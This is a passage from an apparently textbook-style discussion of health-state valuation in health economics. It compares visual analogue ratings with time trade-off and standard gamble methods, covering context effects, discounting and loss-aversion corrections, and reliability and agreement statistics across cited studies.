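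An earlier experiment by Robert Kaplan and John Ernst found no significant context effect, and they stressed the need to define the ends of the scale clearly. But their groups had only 17 people each. Bleichrodt and Johannesson calculate that such a study had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, and note that one of Kaplan and Ernst's comparisons showed a difference of about 0.10. Bleichrodt and Johannesson also defined full health precisely, as the best level on every dimension, and still found a context effect. In *Testing the interval-level measurement property of multi-item visual analogue scales*, 112 people rated three different sets of EQ-5D states, and the set again had a significant effect.

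### Reducing the effect of the set

One remedy is to show each state alone. Bleichrodt and Johannesson conclude that ratings may be useful only when collected this way, though this would make the method much less convenient. Krabbe and colleagues argue instead that people judge by comparing, so they should see the states together. In their study, 48 cancer patients, 27 arthritis patients and 212 members of the public valued the same 17 states. The three groups' ratings were similar, but their TTO values, which they gave one state at a time, differed considerably.

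That agreement is weaker support for joint rating than it looks, because everyone was spreading out the same cards, which would pull the groups' ratings together even if they valued the states differently. But respondents still make comparisons when they see states one at a time. By the fifth state, a respondent remembers the previous four, and she has to compare even the first with something she imagines.

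A better-designed set can remove some of the distortion. In Parducci's formula, J equals R whenever F equals R, so a set whose states are evenly spaced between the extremes produces no distortion. Researchers can use a pilot study to find such a set, although the pilot ratings will also depend on which states the pilot included. They can also give different sets to different respondents and average the results. This prevents one lopsided set from determining the values, but the set each person sees still distorts that person's ratings.

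The remaining option is to correct the ratings afterwards. Rearranging the formula gives R = (J − (1 − w)F)/w, which takes the 0.65 in the earlier example back to 0.5. However, this requires an accurate value of w. If the true w were 0.7, the observed rating would be 0.59, and a correction that assumed w = 0.5 would give 0.38 instead of 0.5. Applying the correction with w = 0.5 to the two ratings of state B gives 0.80 and 0.86, which narrows the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.06.

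Published attempts to correct ratings for context give mixed results. Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee (2001) found in *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion* that the model might correct for context, but the corrected ratings still had no stable relationship with standard gamble values. Wittrup-Jensen and colleagues assumed w = 0.5 and report that their corrected ratings matched Danish TTO values almost perfectly. But their printed formula averages the observed rating with the state's rank, which would add to the context effect instead of removing it, so someone should redo the calculation before anyone relies on the match.

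### Scale ends, round numbers and personal habits

Some respondents avoid the ends of a scale, perhaps to leave room for something better or worse, which squeezes the ratings together. Xavier Badia and co-authors offered this as the reason fewer states come out worse than dead in rating studies than in TTO studies. The Danish value sets fit that pattern, with 10 states below zero from postal ratings and 48 from TTO, but Wittrup-Jensen and colleagues caution that other differences between the methods could explain the difference. Their own respondents did use the ends of the scale, with median ratings of 100 for full health and between 3 and 5 for the worst state.

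The usual precaution is to make the ends of the scale more extreme than any state of interest and to include a very mild and a very severe state among the cards. Rescaling also helps if a respondent has squeezed all their ratings towards the middle by the same proportion, because the ratings for dead and full health will have moved inwards too. It won't correct squeezing that happens only near the ends.

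The opposite problem is ratings that cluster at the ends of the scale, and correcting this statistically can do harm. The Danish team tried a transformation that replaces a rating x with ln((x + 0.5)/(100.5 − x)). It reduces the skew in the data, but makes the step from 90 to 100 nearly eight times as large as the step from 50 to 60. If a respondent followed the instruction to space the cards by their differences, the transformation distorts the differences she reported.

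People also tend to answer in round numbers. Of the 18 median ratings in the Danish postal data, 14 are multiples of five, when chance would produce about four. Rounding to the nearest ten can shift an answer by up to five points, or 0.07 on Ruth's rescaled scale. Those errors should largely cancel in the average of a large sample, but they can easily reverse the order of two similar states in one person's answers.

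A line without numbers gives respondents less to round to. In *Testing the interval-level measurement property of multi-item visual analogue scales*, 100 people rated the same states on the standard scale and on a line without labels or markers, and there was no sign that the markers biased the ratings. Removing them may therefore make individual answers finer-grained without changing the averages much. Researchers used to have to measure each respondent's mark by hand, as Reips and Funke point out in *Interval-level measurement with visual analogue scales in Internet-based research*, but software now records its position.

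Personal habits in using the line are harder to correct for. One respondent may reserve the lower half for states that would leave her bedridden, while another puts any serious pain there. Rescaling lines up their ratings of dead and full health but doesn't remove the differences in between. Having everyone rate a few common states will show who uses a narrow band of the line, but not whether a low rating reflects a habit or a real dislike of the state. Comparing states within one person's answers avoids most of this problem, which is a good reason to analyse those changes and differences before comparing scores between people.

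### Does a rating express a preference?

Many economists doubt that a rating measures a preference, because the respondent can call pain terrible without giving anything up. In *Is there a case for using visual analogue scale valuations*, Parkin and Devlin (2006) answer this criticism and four others: that ratings lack a theoretical foundation, ignore risk, shift with context, and come from people who are not trying to express values.

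If the objection to direct rating is that respondents give up nothing real, it applies to TTO as well, because the years they trade away are hypothetical. Requiring a sacrifice also doesn't guarantee a better measure. *Incentivized and nonincentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* reports that simple ratings predict later choices better than the amounts people say they would pay, even when respondents have no financial incentive to answer carefully. Ratings must therefore contain information about preferences. But predicting which item someone picks mainly tests whether the ratings put items in the right order, and QALYs also require the distances between ratings to be meaningful.

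The economists' objection is more persuasive when it concerns length of life. When researchers use Ruth's 0.53 to calculate QALYs, they treat ten years in the state as worth 5.3 years in full health. But Ruth only compared states with one another and with being dead, and never considered that exchange. In a TTO task, researchers ask about the exchange directly, though imperfectly.

In *Is there a case for using Visual Analogue Scale valuations*, the working paper behind their article, Parkin and Devlin (2004) reply that QALYs did not begin as a measure of individual utility. The early writers spoke of weights, which a minister or another accountable decision-maker could set as policy. On that view, a health service may use average ratings as its weights without claiming that they show what each person would trade. This position is coherent, but the decision-maker then has to judge whether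 0.53 is the right rate for exchanging years in the state for healthy ones, and the ratings alone give no reason to think it is.

Another objection to direct rating is that it leaves out risk. Suppose someone rates slight trouble with walking (21111) at 0.90 and a much worse state (23322) at 0.02, and can have a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of the worse state. The treatment's average value is 0.902, just above her present 0.90, yet many people would refuse it. Ratings therefore can't settle an individual's risky choice. But people do not reliably maximise expected utility, and Parkin and Devlin argue that the appeal of the standard gamble holds only for individual decisions, not social ones. The objection hardly matters when choosing between rating and TTO, since TTO leaves out risk too.

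The positive case for ratings rests on the theory of measurable value functions, which James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin developed in the years around 1980. It takes as its starting point that people can compare improvements as well as states. A function v measures strength of preference if

v(p) − v(q) ≥ v(r) − v(s)

exactly when the person considers moving from q to p at least as great an improvement as moving from s to r. Nothing in this requires a sacrifice. It does have a testable consequence, because two functions that both represent the same person's comparisons can differ only in their zero and their unit. Once dead is 0 and full health is 1, each state has a single value, whatever else is on the table.

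State B fails that test, with 0.615 in one set and 0.715 in the other. Bleichrodt and Johannesson therefore reject the idea that ratings, as usually collected, measure such a function. In theory, ratings could express strength of preference, but people's actual answers don't meet the theory's requirements.

Defenders of direct rating can reply that TTO violates its own assumptions, since its values often change with the length of life offered. Context also affects choices. *Prospect Relativity* (2003) reports experiments in which the available options strongly influenced both which gamble people chose and the sure amount they judged a gamble to be worth. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects ratings because they think a valid method must meet all its assumptions. But it leaves both methods flawed, so the choice between them depends on how large their errors are and whether anyone can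 correct them.

John Brazier and Christopher McCabe (2007) raise a narrower challenge in the title of their response to Parkin and Devlin, *Is there a case for using visual analogue scale valuations in CUA*. They grant that there is a case but ask what ratings add to ordinal data (a plain ranking). Ratings do preserve rankings well. In interviews with 1,332 Danes, *An Assessment of Inconsistencies in the Valuation* (Wittrup-Jensen, Lauridsen and Pedersen, 2008) found an average rank correlation of 0.83 between people's rankings and ratings, compared with 0.60 between their rankings and TTO values. The respondents had ranked the states just before rating them, so some of the closer match may come from copying the order.

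The Swedish and Dutch students' ratings also contain more than the order of the states. If the students had only ranked the six states and spaced them evenly between dead and full health, they would have rated state D, the lowest, at 1/7, or 0.14. They rated it at about 0.40. It is unclear whether the extra information is strength of preference, but Dyer and Sarin's theory suggests a test. Researchers could ask the same people how much they would pay for each improvement from one state to another, and check whether they would pay more for the improvements with larger gaps on the rating scale.

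## Which way time trade-off answers err, and how to correct them

When Ruth said that seven years in full health were as good as ten with moderate pain and walking problems, the interviewer divided seven by ten and recorded 0.70. That value is correct only if every year counts equally for her. Quality checks can't detect whether the years count equally, since even a careful respondent with a well-trained interviewer may care more about the next two years than about the last two.

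### When some years count for more than others

Let v be the value of the health state and G(T) the worth to Ruth of living T years in full health, so that t years in the state are worth v · G(t). If she regards x healthy years as equal to t years in the state, then v · G(t) = G(x), which gives

v = G(x)/G(t).

This equals x/t only if G rises in a straight line. Suppose instead that G(T) = T^r, which makes the value (x/t)^r. With r = 0.8, each extra year adds less than the one before, and Ruth's answer gives 0.7^0.8 = 0.75. The recorded value of 0.70 is too low because the three years she gave up came from the end of the ten, where years matter less to her, and were worth only a quarter of the total. With r = 1.2, later years matter more, so the correct value is 0.65 and the recorded one is too high.

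Discounting has much the same effect. If Ruth discounts at 5% a year, each year of life has a weight 1.05 times smaller than the year before it, and

v = (1 − 1.05^−x)/(1 − 1.05^−t).

For seven years out of ten, this again gives 0.75, but the two formulas differ when the interviewer changes the period. Ruth gives up the same share of her years whatever the period under the power formula, while under constant discounting the share grows with the period. If she values the state at 0.75, constant discounting implies that she regards 7 healthy years as equal to ten in the state, but only 12.9 healthy years as equal to twenty. An interviewer who used twenty years would therefore record 0.64, even though her view of the state hasn't changed.

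For states worse than dead, discounting has the opposite effect. In the lead-time example, Ruth's answer of four healthy years gave a value of −0.6. If she discounts at 5%, the correct value is −0.88, because the six healthy years she gives up come sooner than the ten bad years she avoids and therefore count more. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, point out that composite TTO puts answers from both tasks on one scale, even though the years traded in each task fall at different points in time. If respondents discount, the raw scale understates the gap between mild and very severe states.

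### Two biases in the other direction

Economists long argued that TTO values are usually below standard gamble values because people value later years less. This lowers TTO values but doesn't affect gamble values, because the value of duration cancels out in the gamble. Bleichrodt found this explanation incomplete. If it were complete, the gamble would always match people's preferences at least as well as TTO, since it needs no assumption about later years. But several studies had found that TTO matched them better. He argued that two further biases raise TTO values.

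One is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Ruth starts from ten years in the state, and Life A offers her better health in return for some of those years. If she is loss averse, she needs more healthy years before the two lives seem equal, so her recorded value rises.

Bleichrodt predicted only the direction of this effect, but later work by Lipman and co-authors gives a formula for its size. Let λ be the weight of a lost year relative to a gained one. If years count equally apart from that, Ruth gains 1 − v in each of the x healthy years and loses t − x years worth v each. At indifference,

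(1 − v) · x = λ · v · (t − x), so v = x/(x + λ(t − x)).

With λ = 1, this equals x/t. With λ = 2, her answer of seven years out of ten gives 0.54 instead of 0.70. Her earlier answer about state 11122, eight and a half years out of ten, gives 0.74 instead of 0.85. That closes over a third of the gap with her rating of 0.55. Loss aversion would have to be much stronger, with λ at about 4.6, to close all of it.

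The other upward bias is scale compatibility, the tendency to give extra weight to the attribute in which an answer is expressed. A TTO answer is a number of years, so Ruth pays more attention to length of life than to health and becomes less willing to shorten her life. Lipman and Pachur found some direct evidence of this in *Decision processes underlying health state valuation*. They hid each duration and health state behind a box on a screen and recorded how long 167 online participants kept each box open. Participants who spent relatively longer on the durations gave higher TTO values, but the correlation was only 0.14. It could also arise because people who badly want a long life both look longer at the durations and give up less time.

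Reversing the question helps to separate the two biases. Suppose the interviewer asks how many years in the state would be as good as seven healthy years. Ruth now starts from full health, so she would be giving up health, and she demands more years to make up for it. Loss aversion therefore lowers the value, while scale compatibility still raises it. This version of the question generally gives much lower values, which is good evidence for loss aversion, because scale compatibility alone would raise the values from both versions.

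The table shows the direction of each error when later years count for less and the state is better than dead.

| Source of error | Usual TTO | TTO with the question reversed | Standard gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later years count for less | Too low | Too low | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too low | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Too high | Too high | Unclear |
| Misjudged probabilities | No effect | No effect | Usually too high |

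The last row concerns how people weigh probabilities. They tend to give too little weight to chances above about 35%, and most answers to the gamble are well above that. In Bleichrodt's example, someone asks for a 70% chance of success but treats it as 55%, so the state's true value is 0.55.

### Do the errors cancel?

The gamble's clear biases all raise its values, while TTO has biases in both directions, so Bleichrodt expected TTO's errors to at least partly offset one another. He cites an experiment he ran with Magnus Johannesson, in which TTO values agreed best with people's preferences when the analysis assumed almost no discounting. Correcting TTO for discounting alone could therefore make it worse, because that would remove the downward error and leave the upward ones.

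Errors that cancel on average may not cancel for one person. Suppose three respondents each discount at 5% and answer seven years out of ten. Combining the two formulas, and ignoring scale compatibility, gives v = 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25λ). The errors cancel for the first respondent, who has λ = 1.3 and a value of 0.70. The second has no loss aversion (λ = 1), so her value is 0.75, and the third has λ = 2, so his is 0.60.

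Errors that cancel for one health state may not cancel for another. With r = 0.8 and λ = 1.3, they cancel at 0.70, but a recorded 0.20 should be 0.23. That difference is small, but below zero the errors may add up. Discounting already makes the recorded −0.6 too high. If respondents also give extra weight to the healthy years they sacrifice because they see them as losses, the correct value is even lower.

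Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2008), in *Health Utility Bias*, tested the cancellation argument by using direct ratings as a benchmark. A rating depends on the other states in the set, so it may be too high in one study and too low in the next. These errors should shrink when researchers average many studies, but TTO's errors should persist because they go in the same direction each time. If TTO values are too high overall, they should therefore exceed the ratings across many studies.

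The collection covered research from 1976 to 2004. In each study, the same people valued the same hypothetical states by rating and by at least one of the other two methods. Doctor and colleagues included only states that respondents judged better than dead and, for TTO, only periods longer than five years. They reported each gap between methods as an effect size, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of individual differences.

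| Comparison | Studies | Respondents | Effect size (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating minus TTO | 19 | 2,206 | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Rating minus standard gamble | 16 | 1,318 | −0.23 (−0.28 to −0.19) |

If individual differences had a standard deviation of 0.25, ratings would be only 0.01 higher than TTO values and about 0.06 lower than gamble values. Correcting the gamble for misjudged probabilities reduced its effect size to −0.09, and also correcting for loss aversion and framing brought it to 0.01. Doctor and colleagues conclude that TTO's biases largely cancel out.

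That conclusion depends on the errors in ratings averaging to zero. If respondents everywhere avoid the ends of the line, or if most studies use similar sets of states, a shared error would remain. Doctor and colleagues accept that ratings could have a systematic bias nobody has identified. Their result also doesn't make the methods interchangeable, because an average difference near zero is compatible with large gaps in both directions. In the Krabbe study, which is part of the collection, the two methods were far apart. The collection also excludes states worse than dead, so it cannot show whether errors cancel for those states.

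### Do people give up a constant share of life?

Varying the time period tests the model itself. In *The time horizon matters*, 101 people valued three health states over ten years and again over their remaining life expectancy.

| State | TTO, ten years | TTO, life expectancy | Gamble, ten years | Gamble, life expectancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Moderate | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
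| Severe | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Discounting could explain the statistically significant falls in the TTO values for the moderate and severe states, but it cannot explain the equally clear fall in the gamble value for the severe state, because G cancels in the gamble. Perhaps people think a severe state becomes harder to bear the longer it lasts. If so, the state has no single value v to multiply by the worth of the years, and correcting G won't produce one.

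In *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO*, Attema and Brouwer (2010) measured how much people valued additional years and corrected the TTO values accordingly. If treating all years as equal were the only source of error, the corrected values should have been the same at every duration. Instead, they were higher for longer durations, the reverse of what most earlier studies had found.

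Duration can also change which health problems matter most. In the online Dutch study described earlier, Versteegh and colleagues found that the relative importance of the dimensions of health shifted systematically with the time spent in the state. Correcting for discounting cannot fix this, because it rescales all of a person's values without changing their order. It is safest to use a period close to the one in the actual decision, and not to assume that ten-year values hold for a few weeks of illness or for a lifetime.

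### Measuring a person's biases separately

Corrections are based on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Researchers measure how each respondent treats gained, lost and later years, then put the results into a formula that replaces x/t.

To measure loss aversion, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh asked about 50–50 gambles over years of life. Suppose Ruth gives these answers:

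1. An even chance of gaining five years or losing three is as good as no change.
2. An even chance of gaining five years or nothing is as good as gaining two years for certain.
3. An even chance of losing three years or nothing is as bad as losing one year for certain.

In her first answer, the chance of gaining five years exactly offsets the chance of losing three. In her other answers, she values the chance of gaining five years the same as a certain gain of two, and the chance of losing three the same as a certain loss of one. A two-year gain therefore offsets a one-year loss, so λ = 2.

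The researchers measured discounting by comparing two twenty-year lives. One starts in full health and switches to chronic back pain, and the other starts with back pain and switches to full health at the same moment. The interviewer looks for the switching point at which Ruth finds the lives equally good. If it comes after eight years, her first eight years count for as much as her last twelve. Repeating the exercise within each part traces the whole curve G. The researchers can then use G and λ to recompute every TTO value she gave.

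### How much the values change

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, were the first to correct both TTO and the standard gamble for all the main elements of prospect theory at once. They analysed the answers of 97 students in Rotterdam, who imagined reaching fifty in perfect health and then living another twenty years with an illness. The median loss aversion coefficient (λ) was 2, and 72% of the students were loss averse.

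| State (five-level EQ-5D) | TTO, raw | TTO, corrected | Gamble, raw | Gamble, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21211 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 31221 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 32341 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Before correction, the methods differed by 0.09 to 0.13. After correction, they differed by 0.01 to 0.04, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. However, when Lipman and colleagues fitted standard curves to the students' answers instead of using the measured points, differences of about 0.1 remained.

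The experiment is also evidence against the cancellation argument. Correcting for the unequal worth of years should have raised the TTO values, but this correction alone lowered the value of 21211 from 0.67 to 0.61. Bleichrodt's analysis counts years forward from today, so the last ones matter least. The 2019 correction instead counts losses backwards from the expected end of life, and the students felt the first years lost most keenly. With the median curve for losses, giving up three years out of ten feels like 40% of the loss of all ten, so a recorded 0.70 becomes 0.60. If people think this way, the theory contains no downward bias in TTO values to cancel the upward ones.

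The corrected values are hard to accept. State 21211 involves only slight problems with walking and usual activities, and the Dutch value set puts it at 0.88. The corrected value of 0.49 would make ten years with these problems worth less than five in full health. The students' raw values were already unusually low, and the correction moved them further from the Dutch value set. Agreement between TTO and the gamble does not show that the corrected values are right, because the same estimate of loss aversion lowers both, so an error in it would affect both.

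The 2022 study applied the approach to composite TTO in interviews with 150 members of the Dutch public, 147 of whom gave complete data. The median λ was again 2 when the reference point was ten years. There was almost no discounting on average, but 37% of respondents gave later years less weight and 49% gave them more.

Correcting negative values requires a further assumption about the reference point in the lead-time task. If respondents start from the whole twenty-year life, with ten years healthy and ten in the health state, λ drops out of the formula, leaving only a correction for discounting. If they start from ten healthy years, λ multiplies the negative value.

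| State | Raw value | Corrected, starting from the twenty-year life | Corrected, starting from ten healthy years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11211 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 13313 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 35332 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 22434 | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.32 |
| 24443 | −0.21 | −0.47 | −1.88 |
| 55555 | −0.68 | −0.94 | −3.41 |

The choice of assumption hardly matters for mild states, but for 55555 it moves the mean by about 2.5, more than the whole range of the composite scale. Lipman and colleagues know of no research that shows which assumption is right. When they let respondents revise their own raw values, most changes were downwards but much smaller than the corrections. The mean for 13313 fell only from 0.80 to 0.76. They think the method may overcorrect.

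### Objections to correcting

The extra tasks add error. If Ruth's last answer to the gamble questions above were half a year instead of one year, her λ would double from 2 to 4, and her seven years out of ten would become 0.37 instead of 0.54. The students' answers to repeated questions differed significantly in several tasks, although simulations suggested that such errors did not build up badly. In the 2022 study, the standard deviation of values for 55555 rose from 0.42 to 1.28 under the milder assumption and to 7.79 under the other, partly because the formula divides by the worth of years eleven to twenty. A respondent who cares little about those years can therefore receive an enormous negative value.

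The formula also doesn't change the answers of people who refuse to trade, because when x equals t, the corrected value is 1 whatever λ is. In the 2022 interviews, 15% of all answers had a value of 1.

Even precise measurements would help only if the theory describes what respondents do. The formula for states better than dead assumes that respondents start from the years in poor health. Think-aloud interviews give this some support, but a respondent who starts from full health needs a different correction. The formula also uses a λ measured with gambles, although the time trade-off involves no risk. It doesn't correct for scale compatibility, so the corrected values still contain that bias.

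A more basic objection is that loss aversion may be part of what people value. Bleichrodt treats it as an error because a health service should allocate money by a sound theory of choice, while the 2019 paper explicitly avoids calling it irrational. The reversed question supports Bleichrodt, because if the same comparison gives a different value when the interviewer presents the other life first, at least part of the difference comes from the interview. That justifies some correction, but it doesn't show that λ = 2 is the right amount for Ruth.

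Both Rotterdam experiments suggest that raw TTO values for states better than dead are somewhat too high, which conflicts with the meta-analysis, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much. Researchers who have time to measure loss aversion can report corrected values beside the raw ones and check whether the correction changes a decision. They should not correct for discounting alone and present the result as unbiased. A loss aversion coefficient (λ) measured in one group may not apply to another. Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025), in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, measured λ twice in the same 100 British adults, once for their own lives and once for a ten-year-old child's, because adults are more reluctant to give up a child's years.

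Other researchers try to deal with discounting earlier. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* is about weakening discounting's influence during the TTO task by having people imagine future events. In *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods That Account for Nonlinear Time*, Yu, Roudijk and colleagues (2026) allow for discounting when they analyze paired choices. Both approaches avoid recalculating each TTO answer with a separately measured curve, but neither is designed to remove loss aversion, which had the larger effect in both Rotterdam experiments.

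## How far the two methods disagree, and which is more reliable

Few studies measure each respondent's biases, so most comparisons of the two methods use uncorrected answers. The Dutch experiment behind Ruth's numbers is one of the more carefully controlled comparisons. Krabbe and colleagues asked 104 students, average age 22, to value 13 EQ-5D states by rating, TTO, the standard gamble, paired choice and willingness to pay. For willingness to pay, the students said how much of a monthly student budget they would permanently give up to return to good health. They attended two sessions, ten days apart, in a lecture hall where the researchers projected each state on a slide.

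### The size of the gap

The mean TTO value was higher than the mean rating for all 13 states, by between 17 and 36 points out of 100. These four states cover the range from mild to severe:

| State | TTO mean (standard deviation) | Rating mean (standard deviation) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12111 | 94.4 (8.8) | 68.2 (12.8) | 26.2 |
| 11122 | 86.0 (11.0) | 55.0 (12.0) | 31.0 |
| 22233 | 44.9 (24.7) | 22.1 (13.4) | 22.8 |
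| 33332 | 27.8 (23.4) | 10.7 (9.0) | 17.1 |

The two methods put the states in nearly the same order, and the correlation between the two sets of means was 0.97. They differ mainly in how far apart they place the states. Some trouble with washing and dressing (12111) lowered the score by about 32 points on the rating scale but by less than 6 in the TTO task.

The bottom of both scales was the worst imaginable health, so a student who gave up healthy years presumably expected to spend them in that condition rather than dead. The figures therefore can't be used as QALY values, which are measured from dead, and the gap between the methods might be different on that scale. If the students had judged being dead to be as bad as 33332 in both tasks, 11122 would be worth 0.81 by TTO and 0.50 by rating, and the gap would stay at 0.31. For 22233, the values would be 0.24 and 0.13, and the gap would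 fall from 0.23 to 0.11. The choice of anchor could explain much of the disagreement about severe states, but not about mild ones.

In other surveys, people also rated dead and full health. In *Keep it simple*, Craig, Busschbach and Salomon (2009) analysed answers from 11,483 people in eight countries, all collected with versions of the British MVH protocol. The estimates below, for both methods, are on a scale from dead (0) to full health (1).

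| State | Britain, rating | Britain, TTO | Netherlands, rating | Netherlands, TTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21111 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 32211 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 33333 | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

In Britain the methods never differ by more than 0.08 for these states, while in the Netherlands they differ by about 0.2 for two of them. The Dutch survey had only about 300 respondents, but sampling error is unlikely to explain differences that large. The size of the gap therefore varies even when the protocols are similar. Its direction can vary too. In the British data, TTO gives a higher value than direct rating for the mild state and a lower value for the worst one, a reversal that an average over many states can hide.

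### What the reliability coefficients measure

Krabbe and colleagues used generalisability analysis, which divides the variation in a set of scores according to where it comes from. Some variation arises because the states differ in severity. Some arises because certain people give high or low scores to everything. The rest combines disagreements about particular states with random error. The reliability coefficient is the share that comes from the states:

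reliability = variance due to states / total variance.

Differences between the states accounted for 77.0% of the variance in ratings, students' tendency to score high or low overall for 5.5%, and everything else for 17.6%. For TTO, the shares were 64.6%, 9.9% and 25.5%. The table compares these coefficients with two other measures. Kendall's W measures how well the students agreed on the order of the states, where 1 is complete agreement. The last column shows how often a student put a state above one that was better by definition.

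| Method | Reliability | Agreement on order (Kendall's W) | Illogical orderings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | 0.77 | 0.83 | 3.4% |
| TTO | 0.65 | 0.77 | 5.5% |
| Standard gamble | 0.58 | 0.75 | 6.3% |
| Willingness to pay | 0.49 | 0.80 | 10.6% |

Willingness to pay shows how the first two columns differ. The students agreed fairly well about which states were worse, but some offered almost their whole budget to escape even moderately bad states, while others offered little except to escape very severe ones. The table omits paired choice because its results were unstable. The researchers had left out every pair with an obvious answer, and without those pairs, small changes to the data produced large changes in the scale.

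Ratings did best on all three measures, but the comparison favoured them. Students rated the states together, on two facing pages with a scale on each, and could adjust one state after seeing another, whereas in the TTO task they had to value each state separately. Spreading the same cards along a line also pulls people's scores together, which raises the coefficient. Ratings lead TTO by 0.12 when distances between states count and by 0.06 when only their order does, as we would expect if the shared line helped students to space the states alike. To separate the effect of the method from that of the presentation, researchers would have to test ratings with one state per page, or TTO with all the states in view. Without such a test, the 0.77 is evidence for rating states together, but little evidence that rating itself is more reliable than trading.

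Agreement between people is also an imperfect measure of reliability. If Ruth and her neighbour really value a state differently, a method that records the difference will get a lower coefficient than one that doesn't. For mild states, the TTO values had less spread than the ratings, but for 22233 and 33332 they had about two to two and a half times as much. Some of that extra spread may be error, but people may also truly disagree about how much life they would give up to avoid a severe state.

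The coefficient also depends on the sample and the choice of states. In *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations*, Essink-Bot, Stuifbergen and colleagues (2007) analysed valuations of six states by 187 people from the Rotterdam area, who used rating and two versions of TTO. States explained only 36.8% of the variance across all the methods, whereas Xavier Badia and co-authors had found 75% in face-to-face interviews with a random sample of the public. Essink-Bot and colleagues suggest that their figure was lower than in the Krabbe experiment because their states covered a narrower range and their respondents were more varied. Coefficients for different methods therefore can't be compared if they come from different studies.

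### Would people give the same answers again?

None of these coefficients measures test-retest reliability, which is how closely a person's answers match when she repeats the same task later. The Dutch students attended two sessions, but they did the ratings in one and the TTO task in the other, so we can't infer from the 0.77 that a student would give similar ratings two weeks later.

The Rotterdam survey offers a partial substitute, because people did the TTO task twice in one sitting, once for ten years and once for their own remaining life expectancy. A general tendency to give high or low TTO values across both versions accounted for 42% of the variation in the answers, so the differences between people's TTO values were not just random error. People also had tendencies to rate high or low, but those were weaker. However, respondents may have carried a habit from one TTO task to the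 next, and that habit might not persist for a month.

A proper test would repeat both methods with the same people after they had time to forget their answers. It would also report how much each person's answers changed, because group averages can stay the same when many people's answers move in opposite directions.

### Similar averages, different people

Suppose Ruth values a state at 0.85 by TTO and 0.55 by rating, and her neighbour values it at 0.55 by TTO and 0.85 by rating. Both methods then have a mean of 0.70, so the average difference between them is zero, even though each person's two answers are 0.30 apart.

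Bland–Altman analysis, a standard way to compare two measuring methods, deals with this by reporting the spread of the individual differences as well as their mean. The limits of agreement are

mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences,

and they should contain about 95% of the individual differences if those follow a normal distribution. For Ruth and her neighbour, the mean would be zero but the limits would be wide.

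Balázs and Brodszky (2026), in *Do we agree on health state outcomes?*, found twelve studies that compared TTO with another method in this way, including eight comparisons with other direct methods. The pooled mean difference was −0.01, with a 95% credible interval from −0.04 to about 0.03. Yet nine of the twelve studies concluded that TTO agreed poorly or not at all with the methods they compared it with. The intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 when two methods give each person the same value, ranged from 0.11 to 0.87 for the direct methods.

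The pooled figure says very little about ratings, because six of the eight comparisons used the standard gamble. The other two did involve ratings, and both asked patients to value their own current health:

| Patients | TTO mean | Rating mean | Mean difference | Limits of agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 194 Thai women with cervical cancer | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.005 | −0.52 to 0.51 |
| 57 Norwegians with epilepsy | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.18 | −0.19 to 0.55 |

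The Thai averages are almost identical, but within the limits of agreement, one woman's TTO value could be half the scale above her rating and another's half the scale below. The Norwegian averages differ by 0.18. We can't tell from the review how far TTO and rating disagree, because only one of these two studies shows a clear gap between the averages, and because the review included only studies that used Bland–Altman analysis, which leaves out the Krabbe experiment and many other comparisons.

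Correlations can also mislead here. The lowest one for a direct method, 0.11, came from a comparison of TTO with the standard gamble among Chinese patients with short sight, where the limits of agreement were only −0.21 to 0.21. Most patients gave values near 1, and correlations tend to be low when values vary little. The Thai women had a much higher correlation, 0.52, but much larger differences between methods for each individual. The limits of agreement are therefore a better guide than the correlation to how wrong one method might be as a substitute for the other.

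In the Rotterdam survey, the mean ratings and the mean ten-year TTO values differed by no more than 0.06 for five of the six states. Method alone explained only 1.6% of the variance, but the combination of method and respondent explained 17.3%, because some people's TTO values were high compared with their ratings and other people's were low. Whether people tended to give high or low TTO values was unrelated to how they rated the states. Essink-Bot and colleagues could not trace the different patterns to age, sex, education or health.

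The Dutch students' answers have the same feature despite the large gap in their averages. For any given state, the correlation between a student's rating and the same student's TTO value averaged only 0.23, so a student who rated 11122 higher than her classmates did was only slightly more likely to give up fewer years to escape it. The average correlation between TTO and standard gamble values was 0.69. Part of that difference may be due to timing, because students did the gamble and the TTO task on the same day and the ratings ten days earlier.

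The length of life offered in a TTO question can change which method gives the higher value. For the mildest state in the Rotterdam survey, the mean rating was 0.78, while TTO gave 0.80 for ten years and 0.70 for remaining life expectancy. A report that TTO gives higher or lower values than rating therefore means little unless it also states the period.

### Putting a worse state above a better one

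We can spot some mistakes without an outside standard. For example, a person who values 22223 above 11122 has misread, slipped or lost track. Someone answering at random would get about half of such pairs wrong.

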